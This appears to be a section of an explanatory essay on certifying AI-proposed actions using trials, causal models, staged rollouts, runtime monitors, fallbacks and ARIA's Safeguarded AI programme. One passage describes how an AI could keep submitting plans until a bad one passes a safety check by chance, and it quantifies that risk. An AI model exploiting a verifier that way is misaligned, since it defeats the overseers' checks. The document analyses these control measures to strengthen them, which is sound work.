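Suppose an AI that manages an employment service proposes to offer this counselling to half of the eligible job seekers in every area. The specification requires that an offer raise a person's chance of a stable job after eight months by at least 1 percentage point compared with no programme. It also says that the programme must not lower anyone else's chance by more than 1 point. (These limits are invented, but the results are from France.)

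Of every 1,000 eligible people, 500 would receive an offer. The table shows what a reviewer would conclude from the estimates before allowing for sampling error.

| Part of the certificate | Ordinary trial within each area | Trial that also varies the share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for people with an offer | 2.5 points, passes | 0.4 points, fails |
| Loss for eligible people without one | Assumed to be 0, passes | 2.1 points, fails |
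| Change in stable jobs per 1,000 eligible people | 12.5 more | 8.5 fewer |
| Effect on other workers | Not measured | Not measured |

The net loss of 8.5 jobs is the 10.5 jobs lost among people without offers (500 × 0.021) minus the 2 gained among people with offers (500 × 0.004). This assumes that the rate of loss among people without offers is the same whatever share of people receive them. Crépon and colleagues could not rule this out, though they think their trial may have been too small to show a difference.

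The figures are also imprecise. The loss of 2.1 points was statistically significant at the 10% level but, it seems, not at the 5% level, which implies a standard error between about 1.1 and 1.3 points. A cautious upper bound on the loss is therefore around 4 points, and the true loss could be close to zero. The trial shows that nobody could certify the programme as harmless to other job seekers, though it doesn't prove that the programme destroyed jobs. An ordinary trial would have hidden this problem. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the net number of jobs created was negligible compared with the cost.

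The result depends on the details of the claim. J-PAL reports that the gain over people in the same area had disappeared after 12 months, so a claim about the gain at one year would have failed even in an ordinary trial. A limit on the average loss would not protect people without offers in very competitive job markets, who were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the programme.

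The gains came from fixed-term contracts, and permanent contracts didn't increase. The agencies earned 40% of their fee when a client signed a contract for more than six months, and another 35% if the client was still employed six months later. This looks like Goodhart's law, since a fixed-term contract can earn an agency the same fee as a permanent one, but young graduates may have had few permanent jobs to apply for.

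Young graduates may also have taken jobs from older or less educated workers, but the researchers had no data on those workers. They found larger losses among eligible people who competed mainly with other eligible people, which suggests that elsewhere the losses were spread over workers outside the study. A certificate would have to name those workers and state that nobody had measured the effect on them.

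### Cash transfers in Kenya

Interference can also help people. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a charity's one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. In the 12 months when the most money was paid out, the payments came to more than 15% of annual local output in the villages that received them. That much money could drive up prices and leave neighbours worse off.

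The study covered 653 villages. Researchers randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to high or low intensity. Two-thirds of the villages in high-intensity groups received the programme, compared with one-third in low-intensity groups. In the villages that received it, every household with a thatched roof, which the charity used as a sign of poverty, was given the money.

Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, and recipients' spending had risen by a similar amount. An analyst who compared the two groups would have found little difference and might have concluded that $1,000 has almost no effect. An ordinary trial would have overstated the benefit in France and understated it here, so reviewers cannot apply a standard correction to ordinary trials.

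The difference may come from what was scarce. The French job seekers were competing for a limited number of vacancies. In the Kenyan villages, the average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, and the typical shop or workshop had no workers besides its owner. Such a business can serve more customers without hiring anyone or raising prices. Egger and colleagues offer this explanation as plausible but speculative.

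The researchers also tested directly for the feared side effect. Surveyors collected prices for 70 products every month in 61 markets, more than 320,000 prices in all. On average, the transfers raised prices by 0.1%, and the estimated rise was below 1% even when payments peaked. This is close to the evidence a certificate needs for a side effect, because the researchers named the harm in advance and measured it precisely enough to show that it was small. They also found one possible harm, a slight rise in wealth inequality within villages.

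Randomising whole villages would not have been enough to get these results. The average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages, and much of the effect on businesses came from money paid out nearby rather than in their own village. Egger and colleagues warn that the common method of comparing treated villages with untreated ones may give wrong answers in such densely populated places. They instead compare areas by how much money arrived in and around them. If some effects spread across the whole region, even the areas that received the least money are not a true comparison, and the estimates are probably too low.

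A trial of this kind works only while some areas remain largely unaffected. The payments amounted to less than 0.1% of Kenya's national output and came from foreign donors. The results don't show what would happen if the government paid every poor household and raised taxes to do so.

### How predictable individual lives are

Researchers have also tested how well they can predict social outcomes when nobody intervenes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received detailed data on children and their families and tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting.

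This limits some claims more than others. The records support a 0.95 chance for treated lakes after dry winters, even though nobody can predict whether a particular lake will bloom next summer. Similarly, an average effect on thousands of people can be well known even when each person's future is hard to predict. A certificate can reasonably claim that a programme raises employment by 2 points, but not that it will leave a named family no worse off, if that claim depends on predicting how the family would have done without the programme.

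### Comparing records with trials

Randomised trials are expensive, so researchers would like to estimate the effects of social programmes from records. To test how well this works, they have taken a programme that had a randomised trial, set aside the trial's comparison group, and tried to reproduce the result using records of people outside the trial.

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared the results of standard methods with those of a trial of a job training programme, and many of the methods failed to match the trial. Brett Gordon and colleagues made the same comparison for 15 advertising experiments on Facebook. Although the researchers had detailed information about the users, the methods often still gave the wrong answer, probably because an advertising system shows adverts to people who are already likely to buy.

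*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. LaLonde's study and its successors drew their comparison groups from small surveys, such as one of 15,992 adults. Chetty and colleagues used American tax records covering 327 million people. They trained a machine learning model to predict what participants in a training programme would have earned without it, based on characteristics such as work history, age and neighbourhood. They then estimated the programme's effect by subtracting this prediction from what participants actually earned. When they compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomised trials, the typical error was similar to that of the trials themselves, and 60% smaller than with the older methods.

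Chetty and colleagues use the trials to measure how large the bias in estimates from records tends to be, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked whether there was any. They assume some bias remains because tax records don't show motivation. With that measurement, a verifier can allow for the bias when estimating the effect of a new programme that has no trial.

For example, suppose the records suggest that a programme raises earnings by $3,000 a year, with a standard error of $400. Suppose also that in past comparisons with trials the bias averaged zero and had a standard deviation of $900. (These figures are invented.) The two sources of error combine as:

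√(400² + 900²) = 985

The lower confidence bound is 3,000 − 1.645 × 985, or about $1,380. If the verifier ignored the bias, the bound would be about $2,340. If the specification required a gain of $2,000, the programme would pass only if the verifier ignored the bias.

This serves the same purpose as the Λ in sensitivity analysis, but the size of the allowance comes from evidence instead of someone's judgment. The allowance depends on the new programme resembling those in the trials. That assumption is easier to defend for job training, where 37 trials exist, than for most actions an AI might propose. A trial that randomises people within one labour market can also miss displacement, as the French case shows. An estimate from records may miss it too, even if it agrees closely with such a trial.

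### Language models that forecast experiments

Researchers have tried replacing some trials with forecasts by language models. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 actual effects, as good as or better than those of human forecasters. The version published in 2026 also found that the predictions systematically overstated the size of the effects.

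A high correlation can hide such errors. If the true effects of three policies are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Someone relying on the model would correctly pick the best policy but wrongly certify the middle one as meeting a threshold of 3 points.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of its training, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o, an older model, to simulate group discussions of foreign policy decisions. The simulated treatment effects had the same direction as those in human groups in five of six comparisons,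 but their size could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations for choosing which treatments to test on people. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) mentions weaknesses in language models' forecasts of economic field experiments, particularly where gender, ethnicity or social norms matter.

Simulated people may give lifelike answers but still react wrongly to a change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The difference between 0.90 and 0.825 in the lake example illustrates the same problem, that a model can reproduce the records perfectly and still be wrong about an intervention.

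*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well language models forecast the size of effects. Language models without internet access read economists' preregistered study plans and forecast the results. Vivalt used only studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, so that studies of income can be compared with studies of school attendance. The table shows the results for 862 forecasts from 21 papers.

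| Method | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The models' uncertainty estimates were also realistic. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it in 75% to 83% of cases. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a reviewer can tell which forecasts to trust less.

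These are good forecasts, but many policies have small effects. If a third of people have a stable job, the standard deviation of that outcome is √(1/3 × 2/3), or 0.47. A median error of 0.053 standard deviations is then about 2.5 percentage points, which is as large as the gain in the French trial. The sample may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt could match only 1,459 of 14,103 questions closely enough to a published result, and well-documented studies may be easier to forecast.

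Even without errors, the models would have a more basic limit, because they forecast only what a study will report. If the French researchers had planned an ordinary trial, a perfect forecaster would have predicted a gain of 2.5 points and left out the loss to other job seekers. To get a forecast of a side effect, someone has to ask about it, and checking that forecast requires a trial that measures the side effect. For a certificate, the forecasts seem most useful for deciding which side effects to test in such a trial.

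### Carrying a result to another place

In 1980, the World Bank approved $32 million for a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Workers weighed young children regularly, gave extra food to those who were not growing well, and taught mothers how to feed them. The Bank later chose the programme for a special study, *Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project*, partly because it was so innovative. The programme had weak points, such as its system for referring sick children to clinics, but it appeared to reduce malnutrition. Bangladesh set up a similar project in the 1990s, but evaluators found that it had achieved little.

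The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses this case to show that "it worked there" is not enough to conclude "it will work here". The programme was based on the assumption that a mother who knew more would feed her child better. In many families in Bangladesh, men did the shopping and the husband's mother decided who ate what, so the mother's new knowledge made less difference. Some families also gave the child's extra food to other people, or fed the child less at home because of it.

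Transportability is the study of when a result from one place supports a claim about another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal theory of it using causal graphs. In the simplest case, the two places differ in some characteristic Z that changes how well the treatment works. Write P for probabilities in the place with the trial and P* for those in the new place. Then:

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) × P*(z)

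The effect in the new place is the average of the trial's effects for each value of Z, weighted by how common each value is in the new place. The same calculation gave 0.825 at the lake, where the chances for each kind of winter stayed the same and only the weights changed.

Let Z be whether the mother decides what the child eats. Suppose the programme protects 20 of every 100 children from malnutrition in families where she does, and 5 of every 100 in other families. If mothers decide in 80% of families where the trial took place and in 20% of families in the new place, the average effects are:

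Trial: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 per 100 children

New place: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 per 100 children

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same programme could look like a success in one country and a disappointment in another, even if the original study had no errors.

The formula is valid only if families with the same value of Z would respond the same way in both places. If food is also scarcer in the new place, and scarcity changes the effect, Z has to include scarcity too. The treatment must not change Z, and both places must get the same treatment, delivered equally well. Somebody also has to measure Z in the new place.

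The trial must include every value of Z that occurs in the new place, and this condition may be the hardest to meet. Suppose mothers had decided in every family in the trial. The trial would show an effect of 20 and give no information about other families. If the effect on those families could be anything from 0 to 20, the effect in the new place could be from 4 to 20. Worse, nobody would have had a reason to record who decides, because it never varied where the trial took place.

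Vivalt's older data set, from 2020, covers 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme and shows how large the errors can be. Vivalt predicted each paper's result from all the other papers on the same question, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations and the average was 0.170, although part of this is sampling error in the studies. For an outcome that a third of people have, 0.093 standard deviations is about 4 percentage points. Even several trials of the same programme are therefore a rough guide to its effect in the next place. Chetty and colleagues likewise found that the effect of a single training programme varied substantially between locations and over time.

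The problem also arises when a place changes. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised studies from the United States, in which an offer of a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points on average. It examines whether retraining would still work if AI severely disrupted the labour market. Here Z is the state of the labour market, and trials from ordinary times contain few cases of such disruption. The French trial gives a reason for caution, because displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. To certify retraining for such a period, a reviewer would want results from the most depressed areas in a trial that varied the share of workers in training.

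## Deciding, acting in stages and watching the result

A verifier can calculate that a treated lake has at least a 0.932 chance of staying clear after a dry winter. People still have to decide whether that chance is high enough, how much risk to the fish they will accept in return, and what to do if the lake doesn't change as the model predicts.

### Who sets the thresholds

The lake's two limits imply a trade-off between blooms and fish kills. In 1,000 summers after dry winters, treatment prevents 150 blooms and adds 10 fish kills, or 15 blooms prevented for each extra kill. If we ignore the cost of the salts, treatment is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a fish kill is less than 15 times as bad as a bloom. A swimmer might put the figure at 5 and an angler at 20. Their average of 12.5 favours treatment, but the angler would block it if each had a veto, and data about the lake can't show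 which rule is fair.

In the 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple wanted groups of stakeholders to agree on acceptable risks and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still lists this as an open problem, including for cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known.

For a lake, a reasonable minimum is that a public body hears from swimmers, anglers and the town, then sets the limits and publishes them with the figure of 15 blooms per fish kill, all before the AI starts looking for a plan. Neither the AI nor a contractor who sells the salts should set the limits, and anyone who wants to loosen one after a failed proof should have to go back to the same people.

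### What a refusal should contain

When a safety check rejects an action without giving a reason, an AI can do little except try something else. In many robots, a planner proposes a movement and a separate program tests it for collisions and other dangers. If the movement fails the test, the planner draws another at random. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, July 2026) describes a way to diagnose why a movement failed.

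Their simulated robot had to carry a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table, with a narrow passage on the way. Each plan had five parameters: two coordinates for where the robot stands at the counter, two for where it stands at the table, and the choice of arm. The researchers fitted a probability model to 1,742 successful runs. After a refusal, the method works as follows:

1. For each parameter, it calculates how much probability the model gives to values close to the one in the refused plan.
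2. It names the parameter with the lowest probability as the main cause.
3. It recommends the range of values with the highest probability for that parameter.
4. The planner takes that parameter from the recommended range and draws the others to fit it.

The robot tries the correction once. If the corrected plan also fails, the planner goes back to drawing at random. If every parameter lies outside the range of the successful runs, the method makes no recommendation, because it has no data to base one on.

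The researchers ran 5,000 trials with a good planner and 5,000 with one they had deliberately weakened.

| | Good planner, random retries | Good planner, diagnosis | Weak planner, random retries | Weak planner, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 97 | 87 | 4,280 | 2,674 |
| Average attempts per recovery | 2.04 | 1.02 | 2.86 | 1.13 |
| Average recovery time (seconds) | 24.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 | 16.3 |
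| Trials that never succeeded | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The diagnosis clearly saved time, but it may not always find the cause. The model learns only from successes, and the score in step 1 seems to measure how common a value was among them. The diagnosis could therefore mistake an unusual but harmless position for the cause. Vasantakumaar and colleagues also compared their method only with random retries, so a simpler rule that steers towards common values might have worked as well. They acknowledge testing only one task, in simulation.

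If the AI proposes to treat the lake every year, the refusal should likewise give the limit (0.90), the result (0.825), the variable responsible (the winter) and a change that would help, which is to wait until spring and treat only after a dry winter. The refusal should also make clear whether reviewers have shown that the plan is bad or nobody has yet shown that it is good. CIVeX's four verdicts don't do this, because "reject" covers both cases. The fish claim, for instance, failed only because there was too little data, so the remedy is more data and not necessarily a smaller dose.

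Helpful refusals make it easier for an AI to keep trying until a plan passes. Suppose each bad plan is tested on new data and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 bad plans, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reviewers can limit this risk by capping the number of attempts and dividing the permitted error rate among them. For example, allowing five attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing a bad plan, keeps the total chance at or below 5%.

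### Starting small

A trial makes sense if its result could change the decision and the people affected could live with the worst plausible outcome. Mixers are easy to try because someone can switch them off. Nobody can take the salts out again, so a trial of them has to be small. For example, lake scientists can hang plastic curtains around a few columns of water and treat only those.

| Stage | What people can learn | What stops the next stage |
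|---|---|---|
| Curtained-off water in one lake | How acidity and dissolved aluminium respond to the dose | Either one leaves the range that the model predicts |
| Ten lakes, drawn by lot from twenty | Whether the treatment is far more harmful than expected | Any fish kill that the salts may have caused |
| Half of all suitable lakes, again by lot | How often treated lakes stay clear, and what happens downstream | Too many blooms, or damage downstream |
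| All suitable lakes | Rare and slow harms | Later evidence of harm, which ends the permission |

Ten lakes are far too few to confirm the limit on fish kills, but they can reveal a very high risk. Including the untreated risk of 0.01, the three theories about the fish put the chance of a fish kill in a treated lake at 0.02 (theory A), 0.04 (theory B) and 0.31 (theory C). The chance that none of the ten lakes has a fish kill is 82% (0.98¹⁰) if theory A is right, but only about 2% (0.69¹⁰) if theory C is right. Under theory C, about three lakes in the trial would have fish kills, compared with about 31 if 100 lakes were treated at once.

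If no fish die, the probability of theory C falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. A cautious verifier with α at 0.004 could then drop theory C. It would still keep theory B, under which the treatment raises the risk by 0.03, so the treatment would fail the limit of 0.015. No certificate therefore covers the ten lakes, so treating them is an experiment that their owners have to agree to.

This calculation assumes that the trial could have exposed the harm. According to theory C, storms stir the aluminium up again, so a trial of ten lakes in one calm summer would provide almost no evidence about that harm. The trial's planners should identify the conditions that would cause each feared harm, and wait for those conditions to occur before widening the treatment.

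Choosing the lakes at random also tests the causal graph. In *Who Verifies the Graph?*, Rovai (2026) found that certificates can remain formally valid even when the causal graph is wrong, and that small randomised checks restored safety, though with a trade-off.

### Monitoring and falling back

Once the treatment is under way, a runtime monitor compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Engineers used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber, which was the hardest part to simulate. Nobody has proved how accurately the springs represent the rubber, but a monitor could detect when the ball stops moving as the simulation predicts and switch to a backup controller.

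At the lake, people should monitor the water and also the certificate's assumptions, such as how much fertiliser the farmers use and whether the managers keep their promise about second doses. They should check acidity and dissolved aluminium often because these change before any fish die. They should also look for harms that the model leaves out, such as a fall in insect numbers.

Alarms will sometimes be false. If a weekly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. The response to a first alarm should therefore be a minor step, such as pausing the work and taking new samples.

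The fallback is a simpler controller that performs less well but people have better reason to trust. In one arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier shows, a few steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. This removes the need to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

Suppose the fallback at the lake is to stop adding salts. Each load uses up one unit of buffering, and the fish are in danger at 0. Laboratory results arrive late, so the crew may have spread one more load before an order to stop takes effect. The AI is therefore allowed to order a load only if the lake has at least 3 units. That load leaves 2 units and an extra one would leave 1, so the fish would still be safe. If the lake started with 2 units, those two loads could use up all the buffering. The verifier can check this rule before each load without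 predicting the rest of the summer.

The same approach works for permissions that expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier, but someone has to repeat it more often. Fallbacks also depend on harm developing slowly enough for someone to react, so they would do little about a fish kill that happens overnight.

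### Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulation already requires evidence of benefit and acceptable safety before a drug can be sold. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is illegal in the United States.

American drug law took its present form in 1962. Before then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set time. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. Companies also had to get the FDA's approval before selling a new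 drug.

Drug testing proceeds in stages. Phase 1 usually tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 typically 300 to 3,000, usually in randomised trials. Monitoring continues after approval. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is eventually approved. Some of the others fail for commercial reasons, but all had looked promising in the laboratory, often with a plausible account of how they would work. This is a reason to be wary of approving an action based on a causal model alone.

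Even approved drugs can have unexpected risks. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Later safety problems affected 71 of them, or 32%, and led to 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings and 59 other safety announcements. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. These results show that careful trials can miss many risks, though they don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes, since most of the affected drugs stayed on the market. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

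The precedent supports putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, testing in stages, and monitoring afterwards. It gives less support to proofs based on a world model. The FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show it works, and drug companies can usually find thousands of patients for those trials. An operator with a few dozen lakes has to rely more on the model, so its evidence is weaker than a drug company's.

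### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI to show that certificates of this kind could work for important real systems. Its 2024 thesis centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. Some AI models would help experts build the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs. Training would produce an easily verified controller, with a backup policy in case verification failed. The programme would demonstrate the approach in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds.

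Dalrymple also hoped to change what AI developers and governments would agree to. In a simple game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if developing this approach took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time. Dalrymple estimated that the prevailing expectation was 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%.

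In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid for specialised AI systems. Dalrymple's explanation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably appear anyway. The £18 million went towards better tools for modelling and proof.

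ARIA then also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. These were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA explained that the plan had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and that progress had ruled this out. Projects from the first round continued. The team on one of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

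In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann starts with cybersecurity and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann doesn't explain why agreement has become less likely, but the spread of powerful AI is presumably one reason, because an agreement among a few developers protects people less when others can obtain similar systems.

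The reasons for choosing cybersecurity are clearer. AI is making attacks easier, and results come faster in software than in physical systems. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, also set a precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can extend such proofs to widely used software and hardware. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to prove the main security properties of working components and to state which attacks and assumptions each proof covers.

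ARIA redirected the programme before the planned demonstration, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers fail. But a leading programme in the field has postponed the kind of test from which we would learn most about certificates for lakes, power grids and other physical systems.

### Do the proofs help where ordinary checks don't?

Critics doubt that certificates based on world models would add much even if they worked. Engineers can already check bridge designs and analyse software. For problems they can't check, the critics argue, the world model would have to predict the world about as well as the AI does, and nobody knows how to build such a model in a form people can read. A critic in a discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues adds that having the model predict cautious ranges doesn't help much, because most of the work is building a model that predicts well at all. To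 approve computer code, for example, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an undiscovered flaw.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that some proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

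Defenders reply that a model can cover a narrow subject in detail. A detailed model of the human body might show whether a new chemical is safe to swallow, which no existing tool can prove, without containing everything else the AI knows. That is plausible, but nobody has built such a model. The 2024 thesis looked for first applications in fields with settled science, good measurements and an existing method to compare with, where the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts. Such fields already have ordinary checks, so the gain would come mostly from checking larger systems faster and more thoroughly.

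The lake example partly supports the defenders. An engineer would not discover by checking the pump, the boat and the dose that the 0.90 in the records falls to 0.825 when the AI treats every year. But a graph with three variables and a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find this, so the example supports causal models more strongly than it supports elaborate formal proofs.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

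Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds several arguments to the objection that the world is too complex to model. For example, he argues that a proof that a drone can never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, we should already have some. Even self-driving cars, which have attracted heavy investment, come with no guarantee that they won't crash.

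Steve Omohundro, whose work with Tegmark is one of Dickson's targets, answers in a comment on the essay that formal proof has been too laborious for most uses, but that AI will soon make it easy. He adds that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another participant objects that this works for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. A program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach. Designing the program well therefore doesn't solve the problem of unlisted side effects. Omohundro's stated aim is narrower. He wants to build infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably can't break.

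Dickson also criticises advocates for promising failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that specifications can include probabilities of harm. The lake claim does this by allowing a bloom in one summer in ten. The reply is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro made some stronger claims, which the criticism fits better.

Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with such guarantees only once it was superintelligent, if ever. Dickson did expect AI to help with proofs, but was more doubtful about modelling and specification. AI already gives major help with proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), by a researcher who worked mainly on formal methods for over a decade, calls language models "shockingly good" at producing them. The doubts about modelling and specification remain reasonable, since nobody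 has yet used AI to produce a trustworthy model of something as complicated as a lake and the people around it.

The remaining argument is about whether the real system matches the one described in the proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) includes this match among the things any proof depends on. If a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make dangerous sequences, Dickson asks how the buyer can know that the proof applies to that machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dickson expects such proofs to require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann accepts that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof applies to the system in question, and lists this among the programme's unsolved problems.

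At the lake, an inspector can test the salts on the boat and record each load as it goes into the water. An AI used over the internet is much harder to check, because users can't see which system is running.
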